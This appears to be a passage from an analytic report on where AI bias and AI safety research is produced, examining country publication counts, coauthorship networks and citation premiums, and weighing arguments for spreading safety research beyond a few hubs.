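Research on bias in AI systems is also concentrated in a few countries. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers, of which 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The Gini coefficient for first-authored papers across the 52 contributing countries was 0.78, where 0 means equal output and 1 means that one country published everything. The American share was 58.3% and the Chinese share 1.3% in research on general definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias, which other areas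 often adopt.

The most frequent partnerships were between the United States and the UK (29 joint papers), Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). Researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia were largely absent from these collaborations.

Shrestha and colleagues worry that methods developed in so few places will fail elsewhere. Their example is direct eye contact, which often suggests confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan. A Japanese coauthor might notice that an American test of fairness rewards eye contact, which would improve the paper even if it gained no citations. The study measured where papers came from but did not test how well their methods worked in other countries.

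Recent figures do not clearly show whether American and Chinese researchers are collaborating more or less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been American researchers' most frequent partner since 2017, when it overtook the UK. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports that China is the top partner in AI research for the United States, the UK and the European Union.

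Neither ranking shows that collaboration is growing. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 29%. A country with that share would probably be the most common partner even if researchers picked foreign coauthors at random. AI research is spread widely within China. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counts 156 institutions there that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024.

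Joint papers are much rarer at the most selective conferences. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found authors from both countries on 141 of 5,290 papers (about 3%) at one year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. This does not show a fall from the earlier 14%, which was a share of American articles in a broad database rather than of all papers at one conference. Jia and colleagues found that joint work in the life sciences declined after the American investigations, but AI research may have developed differently.

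### Why citations are weaker evidence in AI

AI researchers often post their papers as preprints months before a conference publishes them. Li and colleagues note that such papers often receive citations before formal publication. A two-year citation count that starts at publication therefore begins at a different time after posting for each paper, and it could favour teams that post earlier. Preprints also weaken anonymous review, since a reviewer may already have seen the paper with its authors' names on it.

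Conference papers are harder to count than journal articles. Zhang and colleagues used Google Scholar because databases such as the Web of Science do not cover all the conference papers they needed. They found 15,337 papers at the three language-processing conferences up to 2021, while Li and colleagues list 7,280 there from 2000 to 2024. Li and colleagues left out short papers, which may account for much of the difference. They also list 23,025 papers for the two conferences on the web and information retrieval, which is surprisingly high, so this figure and the 7,280 may have been swapped.

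Companies describe some of their most influential models in technical reports that they never submit to a conference, so a sample of conference papers omits these reports even if they are highly cited. The American and Chinese data also end in 2021, before the recent rise of large language models, so the premium may have changed since.

Many AI papers come with a model, a dataset or code, and researchers who use it usually cite the paper. These citations reflect usefulness, but they may have little to do with the team's national or ethnic mix. They can also distort averages. If 99 cross-border papers average 8 citations and one paper introducing a widely used dataset gets 1,000, the average for all 100 is about 18.

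A few very highly cited papers appear to have raised the average for American-led joint papers in the earlier version of the American and Chinese analysis. For 2015–2018, Chinese-led joint papers averaged 9.5 citations, with a confidence interval from 9.1 to 9.9. American-led joint papers averaged 13.7, with a wider interval, from 11.4 to 16.0, even though there were more of them. An interval that wide means at least one of these papers had well over a thousand citations within two years. A few such papers are unlikely to explain the whole premium, because joint papers were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%. But the 59% figure may greatly overstate what a typical American team gained from a Chinese coauthor.

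## The case for spreading AI safety research over more places

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In published counts, the United States produces the most AI safety papers and China the second most, although the size of the American lead depends on what each count includes. Some people in the field want the research to spread to more countries, while others think it works best in a few hubs near the leading AI companies. The citation studies can settle only a small part of this disagreement, because most of the arguments on both sides aren't about citations.

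### Where the papers come from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has chosen a broad definition of AI safety. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, it covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. This includes work on explainability, bias and resistance to malicious inputs, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and those labels helped train a program that then sorted all the English-language AI articles in the database. ETO warns that readers who worry mainly about longer-term dangers may have different research in mind.

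ETO's *AI safety* page gives these figures for 2019–2024. Top-cited articles are the most cited 10% from each year, and the last column shows their share of all articles.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
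| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

American authors appear on 21% of the articles and Chinese authors on 12%. American articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese articles 35.5, but Chinese output grew much faster, so the typical Chinese article is newer and has had less time to collect citations. The top-cited share avoids this problem because it compares articles from the same year, and the two countries are almost level on that measure. ETO uses whole counting, which may make Australia look stronger if many of its articles have coauthors in larger countries.

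ETO's current figures on American authorship are usable as a snapshot, but its successive editions don't form a trend. American authors were on 58% of top-cited articles in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 44% in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and 30% in the current figures, but much of this decline cannot be real. *Still a drop in the bucket* found American authors on 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018–2023, or roughly 13,500. The current edition has only 11,829 for a period that starts and ends a year later, although American output was growing. ETO must have changed how it identifies articles or countries, and its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* does describe a revision of its data on authors' affiliations.

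China is less prominent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025, while the United States and the European Union together had less than 25%. That study used fractional counting, so its percentages are not directly comparable with ETO's, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. ETO's restriction to articles in English could explain some of it.

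A narrower definition of AI safety gives a much smaller field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The safety category covered work on advanced systems and misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Fairness, explainability and reliability went in other categories. The classification found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The post lists the organizations behind the papers but not their countries.

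The apparent size of China's AI safety field depends just as much on the definition used. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems, many of them from 11 research groups. ETO's total for China averages 94 a month. Chinese safety research could therefore be accurately described as a large field or as the work of about a dozen groups.

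None of these counts covers the whole field. Laboratories publish much of their safety work as technical reports, and independent researchers often publish on forums. The LessWrong post found only nine conference papers on AI control, the study of how to use a system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and described the preprints, reports and blog posts missing from its count as a large part of safety research. The leading Western laboratories are mostly in San Francisco and London, so leaving out their reports probably makes the field look more spread out than it is. The counts also leave out articles in Chinese, which makes the field look more American than it is.

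### How often safety researchers work across borders

Most American AI safety papers have no foreign coauthor, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. In Shrestha and colleagues' sample of research on bias, which ETO's definition of AI safety includes, 389 papers had American authors. At most 73 of these (19%) had coauthors in Britain, Canada, Germany or China, the four most frequent partners. Of the 79 papers with British authors, 29 (37%) had American coauthors.

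By comparison, Li and colleagues found that 36.3% of papers in the subfield they label "AI" were international in 2015–2019, when that share peaked. Safety research may therefore be less international than AI research in general, but data from one area of safety research are weak evidence about the whole field.

Safety researchers are also divided by subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify each paper as safety (topics such as deception and loss of control), ethics (topics such as fairness and accountability) or a mixture. They then mapped coauthorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

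Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the authors who worked on only one of the two had paired up at random, about half would have. But 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both, and the 83.1% figure seems not to account for them. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. These three percentages are exactly consistent if every collaboration is counted as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. The calculation therefore probably left out the authors who had worked on both, or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice hides many of the people who already connect the two fields.

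Their claim that the two fields depend on a handful of go-betweens should be treated with similar caution. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of coauthors linking safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many coauthors, which is common in science. Their claim that the fields are separate is better supported. Within five coauthorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled data.

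The study did not record countries, but it suggests that moving research to new places won't by itself bring in new disciplines, since a safety group in Nairobi could be just as far from the nearest ethics researcher as one in Berkeley.

### Arguments for more places

One argument is that researchers who work near each other start to think alike. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that putting too much of the field in one place can cause "excessive groupthink and a lack of pursuit of novel ideas". It adds that the British and Californian communities already have different priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both.

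Researchers who work far apart can still think alike, though. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting on existential risk polled its attendees and published 59 responses in *Survey of AI safety*. A commenter complained that the organizers had mostly invited people who share the outlook of a few institutions, including the offices Constellation, in Berkeley, and Trajan House, in Oxford. The commenter estimated that this group represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. If the commenter is right, two hubs more than 8,000 kilometres apart share an outlook, probably because they also share people, money and reading lists. A funder who wants disagreement may need to look for people outside those networks, wherever they live.

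Advocates also argue that researchers outside the West notice problems that others miss. The Brookings Institution's *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* (February 2025) announces commentaries on how people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and elsewhere approach AI safety, and says the field should examine the risks and cultural considerations particular to those regions. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports on a new network of institutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America that plans to evaluate AI systems in local languages and conditions. Companies at the launch warned that nobody can easily test a system in thousands of languages and millions of cultural settings.

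This argument is strong for some kinds of safety research and weak for others. A team that doesn't speak Yoruba can't tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Yoruba. But a mathematical proof about how a network learns is the same in Lagos and London, so a researcher's location matters for that kind of work only if it affects who does it.

Talent may matter more than either. Attendees at the 2026 meeting broadly agreed that the field lacks talent rather than money, yet it recruits hardly anyone from some continents. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* claims that Africa's AI safety workers "can be counted on two hands", and that most also do other work. This is an advocate's estimate, and commenters pointed to several African groups and researchers. Even if the true number is ten times higher, many able people have probably never had a realistic chance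 to enter the field. Oladimeji, who wrote the post, adds that alignment will remain "a Western problem with a Western solution applied everywhere else" if money goes only to San Francisco and London.

The benefit of spreading research to new places depends on which talent is scarce. One respondent to the survey thought that recruiting experienced people who can found and lead organizations was much more important than recruiting juniors. New places can supply graduates fairly quickly, but they may have few experienced safety researchers to train them. Recruiting abroad could then leave more juniors competing for supervisors in Berkeley and London. An experienced cryptographer or statistician in Bangalore who changed fields would help more, since she would bring her own skills and contacts.

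AI safety research can spread to more places within one country. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* objects that work on large language models is concentrated in the Bay Area, Seattle, New York and Boston, and calls for more of it elsewhere in the United States. A new group in Iowa would answer that objection even if it never published with coauthors abroad.

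### Arguments for a few hubs

One argument against spreading safety research over more places is that some of it depends on things only a few companies have. Researchers who study the newest systems may need access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power, or a conversation with the people who trained the system. Oladimeji concedes that training such models from scratch is too expensive for most research groups in the Global South without major institutional backing.

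Laboratory staff also supervise outsiders. The LessWrong post found that 107 of the conference papers had Google DeepMind authors, but Google DeepMind led only 42 of them. It attributes this kind of gap to laboratory researchers coauthoring and mentoring work led by others. The post didn't record where those others lived, so it can't show whether mentoring works best in person. Wagner and colleagues argue that tacit knowledge is hard to pass on over distance, which gives some reason to think it does, especially in a young field with few textbooks.

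Hubs also help people enter the field, because newcomers can meet working researchers there and hear about openings. Even the post in favour of more hubs cites this benefit. A city with three safety researchers offers few such opportunities, so spreading a fixed number of people too thinly could lose the benefit everywhere. The sensible alternative to two or three hubs may be six or eight, rather than one researcher in each of a hundred cities.

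Concentration also makes agreement easier. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* acknowledges the argument that "smaller, more homogenous groups can reach consensus more quickly". Quick consensus helps diplomats draft a joint statement, but it may be a drawback in research, where critics of the hubs call quick agreement among similar people groupthink.

Established safety organizations and their funders are behind a shrinking share of the field's conference papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The method misses some links, and nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but most of the recent growth clearly came from researchers outside the established organizations. Many of them may still live near the hubs, but people can evidently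 publish safety research at leading conferences without ties to those organizations or funders.

### From more citations to less risk

None of these arguments is based on citations, though people do use citation figures to promote international work in AI generally. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) reports an analysis by the publisher Elsevier in which 26.7% of British AI papers were among the world's most cited 10%, compared with a global average of 18.2% for AI. These figures show that British AI papers are highly cited, but not that foreign partners are the reason. Roytburg and Miller use their coauthorship network to argue for conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They did not test whether papers by such teams are better or more cited.

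Someone could still use the citation premium to argue for spreading AI safety research over more places. That argument rests on four uncertain assumptions: that the premium found in other fields also exists in safety research, that it extends to teams a funder brought together, that it reflects better research, and that better research would reduce risk from AI.

The premium may not carry over to AI safety. In the closest fields studied, it ranges from more than 50% for recent joint papers by American and Chinese AI teams to about 1% for international papers in language processing. AI safety overlaps with both fields, and nothing in these studies shows which result is the better guide to it.

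The researchers in those studies mostly chose their own collaborators. If a funder requires a foreign partner, some teams will still form that way, but others will add a name to qualify for the money and may gain little except more paperwork. Teams formed to meet a funder's requirement could therefore do better or worse than teams that formed on their own, and most of the citation studies don't separate the two.

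Citations are also a loose measure of quality, particularly in AI, where a popular dataset can collect thousands. The British reviewers gave international papers higher scores, which makes it more believable that the extra citations reflect quality, but those papers came from all fields, and the advantage varied with the partner's country.

The last step, from good research to less risk, is probably the weakest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This safety technique also makes models perform better, so part of its enormous influence has been to help companies build more capable systems. Conversely, a short report that hardly anyone cites might persuade one company to stop relying on a safeguard by showing that it fails. The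 team behind the LessWrong post considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, but left the score out because language models did it poorly and even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. A citation count can't resolve such disagreements about which papers reduce the risk.

### How much a real premium would add

It is uncertain whether working across borders causes papers to be cited more. If it did raise a paper's citations by 10%, and a funder doubled the share of cross-border papers in AI safety from 20% to 40%, the field's average citations would rise by about 2%. For example, if domestic papers average 100 citations, the field's average would rise from 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102 to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110 = 104.

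The gain is small because 60% of papers remain domestic and another 20% were already international. Only the 20% that change can improve, and each of those improves by 10%. Other premiums give these results:

| Premium caused by working across borders | Average before | Average after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.2 | 100.4 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 101 | 102 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 102 | 104 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 110 | 120 | 9.1% |

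The 1% row is close to the estimate for language processing, and the 50% row is slightly below the American and Chinese figures, which probably include a good deal of selection bias. If half of the new partnerships involved no real collaboration, every increase would be about half as large.

The extra work of collaborating across borders could cancel even this gain. If travel and late-night calls make a cross-border paper take 10% more work than a domestic one, a fixed budget will produce about 2% fewer papers after the change, and the field will end up with the same total number of citations as before.

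Citations are also a flawed way to judge a whole field, because authors cite a limited number of papers. When one safety paper gains a citation, another may lose one. The field's average can rise 2% only if reference lists get longer or more citations come from outside the field. The citation advantage a team gains by working across borders can therefore disappear when every team does so. If cross-border papers are better, the field still benefits, but its average citation count would not show it.

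### Joint papers, grants abroad and moving people

"Spreading AI safety research" can refer to different policies, and the citation studies are relevant to some more than to others.

Funders can pay for coauthorship across borders. Most of the evidence concerns this policy, since the studies compare international papers with domestic ones. The losses that Chinese scientists suffered when their American partnerships weakened suggest that particular partners can matter a great deal. This supports protecting good existing partnerships more than it supports requiring new ones.

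Funding researchers where they live need not produce international coauthorship. If a foundation pays four Kenyans in Nairobi to test chatbots in Swahili, their paper has authors from one country and counts as domestic. A funder who strictly followed the citation premium would decide against this grant and favour adding a partner in California. But the paper's citation count would probably understate its value, because readers tend to overlook good work from places where they know nobody, as American chemists did with Chinese articles. Such policies already exist. Granted AI (2026), a company blog about research funding, reports that the UK's AI institute is distributing £27 million for alignment research to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Counting those projects' foreign coauthors would be a poor way to judge whether the money was well spent.

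A third option is to bring people to a hub. This makes a laboratory's staff more varied in origin but leaves research at least as concentrated as before. The most relevant citation result compares teams at one institution, where those with several inferred origins had a modest lead in AI and no clear lead in most other domains. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes this approach as fitting in, which means placing talent from the South in the laboratories and fellowships of the North. Moving to a hub may be the fastest way to train someone, and it gives junior researchers mentors that their own cities lack, but it also removes the people who could have started groups there.

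These policies can support each other. Researchers who had moved between China and the United States wrote papers with colleagues in the country they had left far more often than similar researchers who had not moved. A fellowship in London for a researcher from São Paulo could therefore lead to joint papers and eventually to a new group in São Paulo, if the fellow goes home or keeps in touch with colleagues there. The researchers who moved were already unusually successful, so an average fellow would probably collaborate less with colleagues back home.

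A funder with more good applications than money could test the policies directly by drawing lots among applicants of similar quality. Some would get a grant to work with a foreign partner, and others would get the same amount to spend at home. After a few years, reviewers who don't know who received which grant could judge the results, and the funder could ask AI developers which of the teams' methods they had adopted. This would avoid most of the selection problems that make the citation studies hard to interpret, though with a few dozen teams it could detect only large differences.

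### When a larger audience is the aim

A wider audience may be especially valuable in AI safety, because a safety method protects people only if developers use it, and developers of advanced AI work in several countries.

Suppose a method reduces the risk from any AI system whose developer adopts it. Developers in one country build half of the world's most advanced systems and adopt the method immediately. Developers in a second country build the other half and have a 20% chance of adopting it, so the expected coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. If a respected coauthor in the second country raises that chance to 40%, expected coverage rises to 70%, and the same method does a sixth more good. This gain is much larger than the 2% gain in citations, but it depends entirely on the assumed effect on adoption, which no citation study has measured.

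Some projects already recruit contributors from many countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) describes itself as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee that includes researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as Berkeley and Montreal. Chinese officials may be more willing to read a document that prominent Chinese scientists helped write, but its list of contributors is not evidence that anyone changed an AI system because of it.

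Safety technology can spread to another country without joint research. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites this as a case where sharing a technology also benefited the country that shared it. A funder who wants a published safety method to spread could likewise pay for a translation, working code or a visit to the engineers who might use it, each of which could cost less than a joint research project.

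Joint work has a clearer advantage when both sides must trust the result. According to the same paper, shared protocols and methods for verifying that countries are keeping an agreement about AI are relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals. An American team could invent a verification method alone, but Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a hidden flaw, so Chinese participation helps make the method usable. For other subjects, the risks may outweigh this benefit. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon involve information that governments want to keep secret, and a partner with bad intentions could plant a weakness in jointly built software. The case for working across borders therefore varies by topic, and a single target for the share of international papers would not account for this.
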